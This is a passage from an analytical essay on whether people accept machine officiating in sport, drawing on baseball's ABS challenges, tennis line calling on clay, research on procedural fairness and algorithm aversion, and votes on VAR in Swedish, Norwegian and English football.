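Evidence from American baseball fans also counts against the view. The ABS animation shows no margin of error, and the fans whom Wang and colleagues interviewed trusted it partly because it looked so precise. League officials have cited a median error of 0.17 inches, or about 4.3 millimetres, which means half of all errors are larger. If the errors follow a bell curve and the figure applies at the edge of the zone, the standard deviation is about a quarter of an inch, and a pitch shown clipping the zone by a tenth of an inch would really have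 missed it about one time in three. One fan admired the graphic for catching a single seam, but the system is least reliable on calls that close.

People will evidently accept a machine without knowing its margin of error. The view might still be right about legitimacy, since fans who have never heard of the error can hardly have judged it tolerable. Its supporters might add that such trust would not outlast a famous mistake. That is plausible, but it remains untested in baseball.

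Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about the governance of sport, explains the contrast better. He thinks trouble starts when rulings don't match what viewers see. A baseball pitch crosses the plate in a moment and leaves no mark, so the animation is usually the clearest picture anyone gets. In cricket, the umpire's call rule deliberately creates a mismatch whenever the graphic shows the ball hitting the stumps but the batter stays in.

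Tennis on hard courts mostly avoids the problem, but it arose in Dubai in 2007, when Mikhail Youzhny challenged an "out" call in a match against Rafael Nadal and Hawk-Eye ruled the ball in. Collins and Evans quote press reports that the mark was still on the court and that Nadal, the umpire and even Youzhny all thought it showed the ball was out. Youzhny said he had only challenged because the point was so important.

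If Pielke is right, organisers can also avoid disputes by letting viewers see only the machine's picture, as the Australian Open's broadcasters did. This would work even if the tracker were inaccurate.

### Clay, where the ball leaves a mark

Organisers of clay-court tournaments can't do that, because players and umpires can inspect the mark the ball leaves in the crushed brick, and television cameras can show it. At the 2025 French Open, Iga Swiatek thought Elena Rybakina had served a double fault, until the umpire checked the mark and found that the ball had touched the line. Swiatek looked too and agreed. She later said it "wasn't such a big deal", according to WTA's *Still seeing it, still calling it* (2025).

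Live line calling broke this arrangement when the tours extended it to clay. At the 2025 Madrid tournament, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark that he thought proved the machine wrong. A year later in Madrid, the system awarded Zheng Qinwen an ace against Rybakina, who pointed to a mark that was clearly outside the line. The umpire would not come down to look, explaining that she was not allowed to overrule the system. Rybakina called it a "stolen point" and said she had no trust in the technology, according to *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026), a column on Tennis.com. At the same tournament, Zverev stopped mid-rally because an opponent's shot had landed long, but no call came. Luciano Darderi also asked an umpire to inspect a mark, without success.

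A mark that contradicts the machine doesn't prove the machine wrong. Clay is loose and uneven, so marks vary in shape, and an umpire can inspect the wrong one. Loose clay may also make tracking harder, because the software has to allow for the clay's depth. Neither method could settle the call on a Carlos Alcaraz serve in the 2024 French Open final. A line judge called the serve out, and the umpire overruled the call after checking the mark. Television then showed the serve out by a distance within the tracker's margin of error of nearly three millimetres.

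Players already know about this margin, which is a problem for the view that machines must show it. Madison Keys told the WTA that electronic calling has a margin of error and that it still gets tricky "when you're staring at a mark that's clearly out" while the board shows the ball touching the line. An error bar would not have satisfied Rybakina, who wanted the umpire to do something about the call. Mirra Andreeva preferred the machine because players cannot argue with it, which made it easier for her to ignore whether a call was right.

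The disputes have not turned most players against the technology. In Stuttgart in 2025, Aryna Sabalenka photographed a mark after an umpire had inspected it and ruled against her, and the umpire penalised her for taking the photograph. She said she trusted Hawk-Eye more than most referees. In 2026, Zverev still called electronic line calling the right way forward, though he thought something had gone wrong with the system in Madrid in particular.

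### Roland-Garros keeps its line judges

The French Open has used these disputes to defend its line judges. When the French federation announced in September 2025 that it would keep them for 2026, the organisers believed that the human eye was still more reliable on clay, according to SuperSport's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025). The federation also had an interest in the decision because it trains the officials. LaPresse's *Tennis Roland Garros line judges to remain in place until 2026* (2025) reported that its president, Gilles Moretton, was proud of them and wanted to keep line judges as long as possible. Moretton added that the players were "driving the train" and might one day unanimously refuse to play without the machine.

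The 2026 tournament tested this position when Casper Ruud lost a set point to a ruling that the television tracker contradicted. Pagliaro (2026) reported in *Mauresmo* that human calls appeared to go wrong against both players on set points in that match. The next day the tournament director, Amélie Mauresmo, said that the machine was "not 100% reliable" and that the tournament would go on trusting people. When reporters asked whether the machine was less reliable than the human eye, she had no answer, and she did not know whether it performed worse on clay than on other surfaces (Tennis Majors, *The machine is not 100% reliable*, 2026).

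That is a weak argument, since line judges are not 100% reliable either. India's cricket board had made much the same demand of the sport's trackers. Mauresmo made a stronger point when she noted that Ruud had not seemed shocked by the umpire's decision. Ruud called the shot "marginal, either in or out", according to NBC Sports' *French Open chief Amelie Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud line-call controversy* (2026). A player may accept losing a set point to a human umpire's reading of a mark more readily than losing it to a machine that nobody may question, even if the umpire is wrong more often.

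In June 2026, Mauresmo left the arrangement for 2027 open, saying only "we'll see". The tournament's annual review was due at the end of that month. Tennis Majors understood that players wanted electronic calling at every tournament, but also wanted the umpire to be able to overrule the machine when the mark plainly contradicted it.

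## The view that people accept rulings they can contest

The tennis players who want electronic calling, but with an umpire who can inspect the mark, are asking for a way to contest the machine's calls. People may mind a wrong ruling much less when they can contest it. If so, a machine arbiter doesn't have to be perfect, or even open about its margin of error, as long as the people it rules against get a fair chance to dispute the call. This idea comes from research on courts of law and is older than ball tracking.

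### A say in the process

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on why people think some legal procedures are fairer than others. They distinguished decision control, the power to settle who wins, from process control, the power to influence what the decision-maker hears. Their early results suggested that people in a dispute want process control but are fairly happy to let somebody else decide.

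LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), a team that included Thibaut and Walker, reported a larger test in *Procedure*. They asked 128 students in North Carolina and 128 in Hamburg to compare twelve ways of settling a dispute. They included Germany because judges there question most witnesses themselves, so Germans might have had different ideas about a proper hearing. All the students read about an assault case in which ten pieces of evidence favoured the accuser and four favoured the accused. Some students played one of the disputants, and law students played the decision-maker. The decision-maker controlled everything in some procedures, while the disputants did in others.

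Students in both countries saw the procedures similarly. The main difference they saw between the procedures was whether a third party controlled the decision. They rated a procedure as fairer when both sides had a good opportunity to present evidence, and as less fair when the third party had more control. But they also thought that a third party made it much more certain that there would be a decision. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants in every role most liked the adversary procedure, in which each side presents its case and a third party rules, and least liked bargaining, in which nobody rules.

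The participants were students competing for a five-dollar prize in an invented case, so the results may not carry over to professional athletes. Tom Tyler, another psychologist, later helped extend this research from staged disputes to people's opinions of leaders and institutions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) review the research in *An integrative framework* and report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure seems fair. If the same is true in sport, a right to contest calls should do more for the system's reputation than for a batter's satisfaction after losing a challenge.

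People may also value the right to contest a ruling without using it. *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought a procedure was, but speaking did not. This could matter a lot in baseball, where players leave nearly all calls unchallenged.

### A small amount of control over an algorithm

The research on courts concerned human decision-makers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied a statistical model instead. They already knew that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it outperform a person, and they wanted to know whether giving people a little control would change this.

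In their first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked in a standardised maths test, and could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. They could use their own judgement or a model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged. When they could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it, and 76% did when they could adjust every forecast by up to ten percentiles.

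The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Participants who could move a model's forecasts by up to two percentiles could barely improve them, because the model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. They changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Yet being allowed to make these small changes raised the share of participants who chose the model nearly as much as being allowed to make changes of up to ten percentiles.

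A third experiment tested whether this goodwill would last after people had seen the model's mistakes. In the first round everybody had to use the model, but only some could adjust it, and they were more satisfied with the process. After all the participants had learned how inaccurate the forecasts had been, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged in the next round, compared with 12% of the others. Part of this gap may have arisen because the participants who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not yet found out how bad they were at the task.

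Dietvorst and colleagues also found this effect when the forecasts came from a person. Letting people adjust an earlier participant's forecasts raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41%. In the same experiment, letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts raised the share from 46% to 69%.

Letting people adjust the model improved accuracy in these experiments, because the model was better than most people and more of them used it when they could adjust it. But a company could presumably use the same small concession to win acceptance for a bad model. People's willingness to use the model hardly depended on how much their adjustments could change, so it is weak evidence of whether the model deserved their trust.

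### Appealing from the umpire to the machine

Baseball players lack even the small share of decision control that a forecaster has when adjusting a model. A batter can challenge a strike by tapping his helmet, but he cannot argue his case or adjust the machine's ruling, which is final. He does decide whether the tracking data will count, which is a crude form of process control. Each team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice.

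Baseball offers limited evidence about contesting machines, because players can contest the umpire's call but not the machine's. If players like the system, they like being able to appeal from a person to a machine. They might still object to a machine whose own calls they could not question.

The league's 2024 survey seems to support this view, since challenges were the most popular option. Wang and colleagues point out that both players and fans would rather have umpires make every call than have technology do so.

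This also makes the survey hard to interpret as support for the right to contest. Challenges and all-human umpiring were both more popular than full automation, but the umpire makes the first call under both. One of those two options was the choice of 92% of players and coaches and 77% of fans. Some of them may have cared mostly about keeping the umpire, and others may have picked challenges as a compromise between two extremes.

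Players also had interests to protect. Full automation would make framing useless, and teams value catchers partly for their framing. Wang and colleagues found that four considerations shaped the system: technical feasibility, economic interest, the integrity and stability of the game, and the wish to preserve gamesmanship, meaning the ways players try to gain an edge within the rules. The survey therefore shows that players did not want full automation, but it doesn't show why.

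### The first full season

In 2026, the system's first regular season in the major leagues, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, according to the Associated Press. Pitchers rarely challenged. Catchers receive the ball directly behind the plate and have a better view of where it crossed.

Most players who spoke to reporters at the All-Star Game in July were positive about the challenge system, according to WJOX-FM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026). Dylan Cease, a pitcher for Toronto, said he liked the system when it went his way and disliked it when it didn't, but had accepted it and found it entertaining. This is roughly what Brockner and Wiesenfeld would predict, since his feelings about a ruling depended on the result but his opinion of the system did not. Mike Trout of the Los Angeles Angels called running out of challenges "a game-changer".

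New York Yankees manager Aaron Boone told the Associated Press that challenging a call was "like a new muscle for players to learn", because a player has about a second to judge both the pitch and the situation. Houston manager Joe Espada thought batters had become more selective and pitchers had to throw more strikes.

The comments come from a small group of All-Stars, who were having good seasons and speaking at one of the league's own showcase events. Still, they suggest that the system had not caused the kind of anger that VAR has in football. Cease's word "entertaining" also suggests that some of the goodwill had little to do with justice.

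### How many wrong calls stand

ABS could have corrected far more mistakes than it did. In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) collected about 354,700 calls that players could in principle have challenged during the 2026 season, and counted 10,558 challenges, or about 30 per 1,000 calls. At the season's overturn rate of 54%, ABS reversed about 16 of those 30 and upheld the other 14. The challenge rate would be lower if it were measured across all pitches, because the umpire has nothing to call when the batter swings.

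The number of mistakes among those 1,000 calls is harder to establish, because nobody officially reviews a call that no player challenges. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) analysed more than four million calls from 2015 to 2026. About a fifth were on pitches within three inches of one edge of the zone and well away from the corners. In 2026, umpires called about 20% of these pitches wrong, judged by the ABS zone. A fifth of a fifth is 4%, or about 40 mistakes per 1,000 calls. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the corners and the occasional wrong call on a pitch nowhere near the edge.

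Umpire Scorecards' 2025 accuracy grades for individual umpires would imply between 40 and 90 mistakes per 1,000 calls. Those grades use a different strike zone from the one ABS has applied since 2026, so the upper figure is only a rough guide.

| Per 1,000 calls | If 40 are wrong | If 90 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 30 | 30 |
| Overturned | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong calls that stand | 24 | 74 |
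| Share of wrong calls corrected | 40% | 18% |

On either estimate, most wrong calls stand. Players' challenges also recovered only part of the value of correcting them all. Recovering most of it might have satisfied players even if many minor mistakes stood. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimated each wrong call's value in runs, using the number of runs teams usually go on to score in each situation. In the 983 games after the All-Star break, correcting every wrong call would have been worth 1.347 runs a game across both teams. Players' challenges recovered 0.452 runs, or about a third.

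Many of the calls that stood were not especially close, either. Lee and colleagues found that when an umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it only about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side challenged between 31% and 65% of the time. Teams with one challenge left were nearly as willing to challenge as teams with two, so saving challenges for later explains little of this. Players can't see the pitch as well as the cameras can, and their decisions followed the information they had on the field much more closely than the exact position of the ball.

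Challenges may prevent some mistakes as well as correct them, because umpires moved their own strike zone towards the machine's in 2026. Full automation would still eliminate nearly all the remaining errors, at least as measured by the machine's zone, but players had said they didn't want it. This counts strongly against the view that people want accuracy above everything else.

The right to contest calls is a plausible explanation. Under the old system, a batter who gets a bad call can blame the umpire. If he lets the same call stand under ABS, he must partly blame his own judgement or his teammates' wasted challenges, so he has less reason to be angry with the league. Lee and colleagues caution that a player who doesn't challenge may have agreed with the call, failed to notice the mistake or decided to save the challenge, so the lack of a challenge is poor evidence that he accepted the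 call.

### Whether challenges reward the wrong thing

A right that people must choose when to use benefits those who choose well. Both teams are normally entitled to correct rulings, so this advantage can be unfair even in a sport, where skill is supposed to decide who wins. If an umpire makes the same mistake against two batters and only one has a challenge left, only that batter can get the call corrected.

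Pipping-Gamón and colleagues worked out how a team should choose. Suppose that q is the probability that the machine will overturn the call, G is the number of runs the team expects to gain if it does, and L is the value, also in runs, of the future corrections that the team gives up by losing a challenge. Challenging is worthwhile when

qG > (1 − q)L

which is the same as

q > L / (G + L)

How confident a player should be before challenging a call depends heavily on the game situation. Kansas City's Starling Marte took a called third strike with two outs and runners on first and second, which ended the inning. The tracking data put the pitch about 2.4 inches outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge. A successful challenge would have loaded the bases and gained his team 0.782 expected runs, while a failed one would have lost it 0.090. He therefore needed only a 10% chance of being right.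 Cincinnati's Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch of a turn at bat with nobody on base and won. The correction gained his team 0.032 expected runs, but a failed challenge would have lost it 0.085, so he needed a 73% chance of being right. Lowe's decision to challenge was probably worse than Marte's decision not to, even though Lowe got the call corrected.

Marte's mistake is easier to understand given how poorly batters can judge a pitch. The researchers' main model assumes that a batter's error in judging a pitch's location has a standard deviation of 2.9 inches, about the width of the ball, compared with 1.8 inches for the fielding side. These figures may overstate how badly players see, because the model attributes all the inconsistency in their decisions to perception. Under the model, a batter who thought Marte's pitch had missed by 2.4 inches should have put the chance of an overturn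 at only 39%, which was still nearly four times the chance he needed.

The researchers built a policy from games in the first part of the season and tested it on the 983 later games. Assuming the same eyesight, it recovered 0.536 runs a game, 18.5% more than the players did. It did this by challenging 6.1 times a game instead of 4.6, although its overturn rate was 44%, compared with the players' 55%. The calculation assumes the rest of each game would have stayed the same, when a changed call would have affected what happened next. Even so, it gives a good reason not to judge teams by their overturn rate, because a player who challenges only when certain will have a high rate but leave many mistakes uncorrected.

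The catchers' records for the season illustrate this. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the highest rate among catchers with at least 75, but he was not among the six catchers the Associated Press listed as preventing the most runs. Milwaukee's William Contreras led that list, winning only 57% of his challenges but making 185 of them.

Players did understand some of this logic. By mid-June they had won 59% of challenges on the first pitch of a turn at bat, but only 38% with a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the turn, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. They accepted worse odds when they had more to gain. Mikhail Youzhny did the same in Dubai when he challenged an important point without believing he was right. Tennis players have had much longer to learn, and research by the economist Ran Abramitzky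 and colleagues found that they used challenges almost optimally.

In baseball, Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. By the usual rule of thumb that ten runs are worth a win, that gap is about three wins in a 162-game season. Some of it was probably luck, and some depended on how often umpires made mistakes against each team. The Los Angeles Dodgers and Tampa Bay both reached the playoffs despite being among the six worst teams at challenging. The gap is therefore a real but fairly small objection to the system's fairness between clubs.

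The imbalance between batters and pitchers is larger. After the All-Star break, challenges recovered 42% of the runs available to the fielding side but only 26% of those available to the batting side. Every team bats and fields, so this affects clubs about equally. But an individual batter never benefits from the catcher's better view, so he has more reason to complain than a club does.

### Leagues that allow no challenge

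Korea's league doesn't allow challenges, yet its fans rated ABS above the other new rules. Fans, at least, can evidently accept a machine whose calls nobody may contest. Players had to comply whether they accepted it or not, and some plainly wanted more explanation than they got. As a partial substitute, Lee and colleagues describe Korean dugouts using hand signals, or a board with nine numbered squares, to tell players where the machine had placed a pitch, so that they could adjust to a ruling they couldn't change.

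Tennis is also difficult to reconcile with this view. Players at most top events lost the right to challenge line calls when live electronic calling was introduced, and on hard courts they mostly accepted the change calmly. If people had to be able to contest rulings in order to accept them, removing that right should have caused much more trouble.

People may want to contest a ruling mainly when they can appeal to something better. In baseball, a player can have an umpire's call checked by twelve cameras. On a hard tennis court, a player who doubts the cameras has no more reliable evidence to appeal to, so losing the right to challenge matters little. On clay, the ball leaves a mark, and the loudest demands for an umpire who can overrule the machine have come from players who could see one. This would explain why challenges are so popular in baseball without implying that they are necessary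 everywhere.

Korea and the United States also differ in how their leagues adopted ABS, which makes it difficult to attribute the goodwill towards the American system to challenges alone. The American league tried both formats in the minor leagues and surveyed its players before it chose challenges. In Korea, the club presidents decided. Some of the goodwill may come from the American league having asked players what they wanted.

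## The view that those who live under the rulings must agree to them

On one view of legitimacy, a machine's right to decide comes from the people who live under its rulings. Asking them, as American baseball players were asked, therefore matters more than accuracy or the right to dispute a call, and they may turn down a system that would correct many mistakes.

Football is the best test of this view because VAR has made refereeing more accurate, many supporters dislike it anyway, and clubs in several countries have voted on whether to have it. VAR is mostly people reviewing video, so the votes were as much about outside review as about machines. But automated tracking now decides part of some rulings, and a few of these rulings have caused furious disputes.

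### From the check to the final decision

Suppose a referee allows a goal and a defender complains of a push earlier in the move. In the video room, the video assistant referee (VAR) reviews the attack, including how the team won the ball. The VAR can hear everything the referee says but has to press a button to reply. If the check delays the restart, the referee keeps a finger to the earpiece to show that it is still under way.

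If the VAR reports a probable clear and obvious error, the referee can start a review by drawing a television screen in the air. Under IFAB's protocol, referees go to the pitchside screen for matters of judgement, but not usually for matters of fact. Officials should generally use slow motion only for facts, and watch a tackle at normal speed to judge its force. Reviews have no time limit because the protocol puts accuracy ahead of speed.

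In a handball decision, whether the ball touched an arm is a question of fact, but whether the player should be punished for it is often a matter of judgement.

Offside is more factual than handball. Broadly, an attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if any part of their head, body or feet is closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. Semi-automated offside technology tracks the players and immediately sends information about their positions to the VAR. According to IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026), an advanced version also sends it straight to the assistant referees. According to Front Office Sports' *Fans Are Waging War on VAR. Can the Tech Survive the Backlash?*, the Premier League's version uses more than two dozen cameras to build a digital model of play, and its maker expected it to cut some checks from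 minutes to seconds. People still have to judge whether a player in an offside position interfered with play or an opponent.

Under the "clear and obvious" standard, a doubtful penalty decision stands whichever way the referee ruled. Two identical tackles can therefore have different results, much as two identical balls can in cricket under umpire's call.

The referee has the final say but rarely uses it against the VAR. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, examined reports of 1,520 Premier League matches and found that VARs had sent referees to the screen 250 times. In five cases the referee had not seen the incident the first time. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times, or 95%. This doesn't prove that referees defer to the VAR, because VARs are supposed to intervene only when the referee has probably made a mistake. But supporters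 who see the referee walk to the screen have good reason to expect the decision to change.

The protocol even allows a referee to walk to the screen for a purely factual decision if this will help "sell" it, for instance late in a close match. The walk is meant to help people accept the decision, since it can't make an offside measurement more accurate.

### What the accuracy figures measure

IFAB consists of FIFA, football's world governing body, and the football associations of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It approved VAR unanimously in March 2018, after its members saw an analysis by the Belgian university KU Leuven of two years of trials, according to IFAB's *Historic step for greater fairness in football*. FIFA's *VAR discussed at IFAB media briefing* (2018) reported that, in 972 competitive matches, the share of reviewable decisions that were correct rose from 93%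 to 98.8%, and VAR took up an average of 55 seconds per match.

The researchers, Spitz and colleagues, later published *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020), which covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries. They counted 9,732 checks, or between four and five a match, half of which took 22 seconds or less. Only 795 led to a review, about one every three matches. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, so VAR eliminated nearly four in five of the errors.

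The researchers used panels of five to ten referees to decide which rulings were correct, and left out "grey zone" incidents on which the panel disagreed. Walker and colleagues call this sensible but still think the conclusions are open to dispute. Leaving out these incidents gave the researchers a usable ground truth, but it also removed many of those that supporters argue about most. The 98.3% figure is best read as VAR's accuracy on decisions where referees agree about the answer.

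In England, the clubs set up a panel in 2022 so that the refereeing body, PGMO, would no longer assess its own work. Three of the panel's five members are former players or coaches, and the league and PGMO each supply one. BBC Sport published the panel's figures.

| Premier League season | Decisions changed after review | VAR errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 116 | 38 |
| 2023–24 | 110 | 31 |
| 2024–25 | 108 | 18 |
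| 2025–26 | 105 | 25 |

In 2025–26, VARs missed 20 errors they should have corrected and intervened wrongly three times. Referees also wrongly rejected the VAR's advice twice. VARs corrected far more decisions than they made worse. The panel found another 29 refereeing mistakes that were not clear enough for the VAR to correct. The panel was often divided, and in eight of the 20 missed cases it voted only three to two that the VAR should have intervened.

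### What supporters dislike

None of this has made VAR popular. The Football Supporters' Association (FSA), which represents fans in England and Wales, surveyed almost 8,000 followers of Premier League clubs in early 2026. Of these, 75.7% did not support VAR, and only 3.3% thought it had improved going to a match, according to Chelsea Supporters Group's *FSA Survey* (2026). More than nine in ten said it had taken the spontaneous joy out of celebrating goals.

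The average delay fell from 64 seconds a match in 2023–24 to 47 in 2025–26, by PGMO's count, but a few checks take much longer. In March 2024, a check that denied West Ham a late winner against Aston Villa stopped the game for more than five and a half minutes. The possibility of a check also affects how fans celebrate goals that stand. Ole Kristian Sandvik of the Norwegian supporters' alliance told Front Office Sports that fans used to look at the referee and know whether a goal counted, but now "we can't celebrate without reservation".

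This may explain an odd result in the FSA survey. The Irish Examiner's *More than 90% of fans think VAR has made football worse* reports that a narrow majority supported reviews of red cards, but most opposed them for offside. If supporters cared mainly about whether a question had a factual answer, they should have preferred the offside reviews. But an offside review, unlike most red card reviews, can cancel a goal that thousands of people have just celebrated.

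People in the stadium may also know less about a check than people at home. Sandvik complained that Norwegian crowds had no idea what officials were looking at, while television viewers could watch the replays. English referees began announcing decisions to the crowd in 2025–26, and 58% of fans in the FSA survey wanted to keep the announcements.

Another complaint is that the standard varies between competitions. Referees went to the screen 0.36 times a match in the Champions League, Europe's top club competition, compared with 0.15 in the Premier League, according to *Is VAR being used differently at the World Cup*. An English club can therefore play under two standards for what counts as a clear mistake in the same week. Some of this variation is probably unavoidable. When Tom Webb of Coventry University showed elite referees footage of tackles, the referees split evenly on whether the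 tackles were fouls.

Supporters have not grown to like VAR with experience. In May 2026, 59% of regular Premier League viewers thought it was working badly, almost the same as the 60% who thought so halfway through its first season, according to YouGov's *59% of fans believe VAR has worked badly in the Prem*. Yet VAR errors had fallen by a third since 2022–23.

### Sweden says no

Swedish clubs must be at least 51% owned by their members, who are mostly fans, and this gave opponents of VAR a way to stop it. A trial was due in autumn 2024, and Fredrik Reinfeldt, the president of the Swedish football association, had once called VAR the future. But 18 of the 32 leading clubs and two regional associations opposed it, so the association never put the proposal to a vote, as Mewis reported in *VAR plans scrapped in Sweden, after widespread club and fan pressure*. Reinfeldt said he was respecting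 "the democratic rules of the game".

Svante Samuelsson, of the body that runs the Swedish league, told Front Office Sports that the issue had become symbolic: "Who are the clubs for?" The clubs also had a financial reason to listen. In 2023 they earned, on average, 17% of their income from tickets and refreshments and 11% from broadcasting. Manchester City, the English champions, earned 10% from attendance and 42% from broadcasting.

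Sweden fits the consent view well. Clubs refused VAR, which would probably have corrected many errors, and the association accepted their decision. Most of the clubs had little direct experience of VAR, though they could easily watch how it worked elsewhere.

### Norway votes twice

Members also control Norway's clubs, but VAR arrived there before they had discussed it. *The house of Lise*, Johnsen's sharply critical article in the football magazine Josimar, describes how this happened. In 2020, the Norwegian federation's annual congress agreed to "examine the possibilities of introducing VAR", in one line of a 21-point strategy. Seven months later, the company selling the league's media rights told bidders that the congress had approved VAR. The boards of 15 of the 16 top-flight clubs then backed it without asking their members, and the federation's board adopted it in November 2021. The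 federation's general secretary later admitted that the promised examination had never taken place.

Protests began as soon as VAR was introduced in 2023. Supporters stayed silent, sat down or walked out. In July 2024, fans at Rosenborg's match against Lillestrøm threw fish cakes and tennis balls onto the pitch until the referee abandoned the game. The federation asked supporters to stop and argue their case through their clubs instead. They did, and many clubs had record turnouts at their meetings.

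In January 2025, the 32 clubs in Norway's top two divisions voted 19 to 13 to scrap VAR. Their chairman, Cato Haug, said most of them thought "the current version of VAR does not work well enough", according to Associated Press' *Norwegian soccer clubs vote to drop VAR, setting up decision in March* (2025). This complaint was about VAR's performance, so a better system might have resolved it.

The federation's president, Lise Klaveness, had said the clubs' view would weigh heavily. A week later, her board unanimously recommended keeping VAR. She argued that the board had to consider the whole of Norwegian football, and she read out a letter from UEFA, the European governing body. UEFA said the congress was free to decide, but warned that Norwegian referees would find international matches harder if they did not use VAR at home.

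On 1 March the congress voted 321 to 129 to keep VAR. Newsday reported that every active member club could vote, along with county leaders and the federation's board, and that most of the clubs would never play a match with VAR. When the new season started, supporters around the country stayed silent for the first 15 minutes of matches under banners that read "defend democracy".

### Who counted as the community

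In Norwegian football, VAR was only used in the top division. Johnsen reports that clubs which had played with it voted 13 to 6 (68%) to scrap it. The remaining clubs must then have voted 7 to 6 to keep it. At the congress, however, 71% of the votes were for keeping it.

| Decision | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2018 | FIFA and the four British associations | Unanimous approval |
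| Sweden, 2024 | The national association, after hearing from clubs and districts | No VAR; 18 of 32 leading clubs opposed it |
| England, 2024 | The 20 Premier League clubs | 19–1 to keep VAR |
| Norway, January 2025 | The 32 clubs in the top two divisions | 19–13 to scrap VAR, as advice to the federation |
| Norway, March 2025 | Member clubs, county leaders and the federation's board | 321–129 to keep VAR |

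Letting the affected people decide doesn't settle the matter, because people are affected in different ways. Unlike a top-flight club, a village club can't lose a match to a VAR decision, but it belongs to the federation that runs VAR, and some of its referees may hope to work in the top division. Many delegates from small clubs said they were voting to help referees, the group most in favour of VAR according to the federation's own inquiry. That was a reasonable concern, but top-flight supporters could still object that people who would never sit through a VAR check had outvoted them.

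Opposition to VAR among the leading clubs was about as strong in Sweden (56%) as in Norway (59%). The results differed because the Swedish association treated the clubs' opposition as decisive, and because Norway already had VAR, so its opponents had to win a vote to remove it.

Norway's football congress may have given VAR a better democratic claim than it has almost anywhere else, yet supporters still didn't accept it. They had followed the procedure the federation recommended and won the clubs' vote, but the congress's vote took precedence.

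In England, supporters had no formal say over VAR. The Premier League's clubs adopted it unanimously in 2018, and in June 2024 they voted 19 to 1 against a proposal by Wolverhampton Wanderers to scrap it. Nearly all the clubs consented, but they are businesses that earn a lot from television, and their interests can differ from those of supporters who attend matches.

### The World Cup of 2026

National associations had even less direct control over VAR at the 2026 World Cup. FIFA ran the tournament, and IFAB had just widened VAR's powers. VARs could now correct a red card that followed a clearly wrong second yellow, and a card given to a player on the wrong team. Competitions could also let them correct wrongly awarded corner kicks. On 31 May, shortly before the tournament, IFAB (2026) extended these powers to certain fouls by the attacking team before a corner or free kick.

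IFAB was still willing to leave some mistakes uncorrected to protect the flow of the game. According to Adomonline's *Wider VAR scope and more countdowns for World Cup*, VARs could cancel a wrong second yellow card but could not recommend one that the referee had missed, because that might mean a review every time a player with a yellow card made a tackle.

More reviews did not immediately make VAR more unpopular. *Is VAR being used differently at the World Cup* observed in June that VAR seemed less intrusive there than in the Premier League, partly because the VARs were quicker, even though they intervened more often. VAR became more unpopular when close decisions began to knock teams out.

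Switzerland lost its quarter-final against Argentina after the VAR used one of these new powers. The referee first booked Argentina's Leandro Paredes for fouling Breel Embolo. On the VAR's advice, he watched the replay, decided that Embolo had dived, and sent him off with a second yellow card. Argentina won 3–1 after extra time. *What to know about new rules and technology* (Robson, 2026) explains that the VAR had acted under the "mistaken identity" rule.

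But nobody had mistaken Embolo for Paredes. The referee had changed his mind about what the offence was, and IFAB's protocol lets officials review only who committed it in such cases. After the tournament, IFAB said officials must not repeat this kind of intervention unless the protocol changed, according to Nahon's *L'IFAB recadre la FIFA après la Coupe du Monde 2026*. La Nación's *La FIFA respaldó la expulsión de Embolo ante Argentina* (2026) reported that FIFA, a member of IFAB, maintained that the officials had applied the rule correctly. Even teams that had accepted the new rule could fairly say they had not agreed to this use of it.

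In Croatia's round of 32 match against Portugal, Josko Gvardiol seemed to have equalised in stoppage time. But a sensor in the ball, which took 500 readings a second, registered a slight touch by Igor Matanovic that made Gvardiol offside. The ball may have only brushed Matanovic's hair, and replays did not clearly show the touch. The Croatian federation supported VAR in general but called this "an abuse of technology", according to Prothom Alo's *FIFA's embrace of technology backfires in controversy-riven World Cup* (2026).

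If the sensor was right, so was the ruling, and the federation's objection makes more sense as one about what it had agreed to. IFAB introduced its VAR trials in 2016 with the slogan "minimum interference, maximum benefit", and explained in *Video assistant referees (VARs) experiment* that it was not aiming for 100% accuracy because that would destroy the game's flow and emotion. People who agreed to VAR on those terms had not obviously agreed to a search for touches that nobody could see.

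FIFA's head of refereeing, Pierluigi Collina, took the broader view that a VAR could intervene even if a foul wasn't obvious, provided the referee had missed it. In FIFA's *We are not influenced by anyone* (2026), he defended the decision to disallow an Egyptian goal against Argentina for a foul at the other end of the pitch, saying, "We believe that a foul is a foul." The protocol partly supports him, since it covers "serious missed incidents" as well as clear errors. But on his reading, a referee who misses a foul is more open to review than one who sees it and misjudges it.

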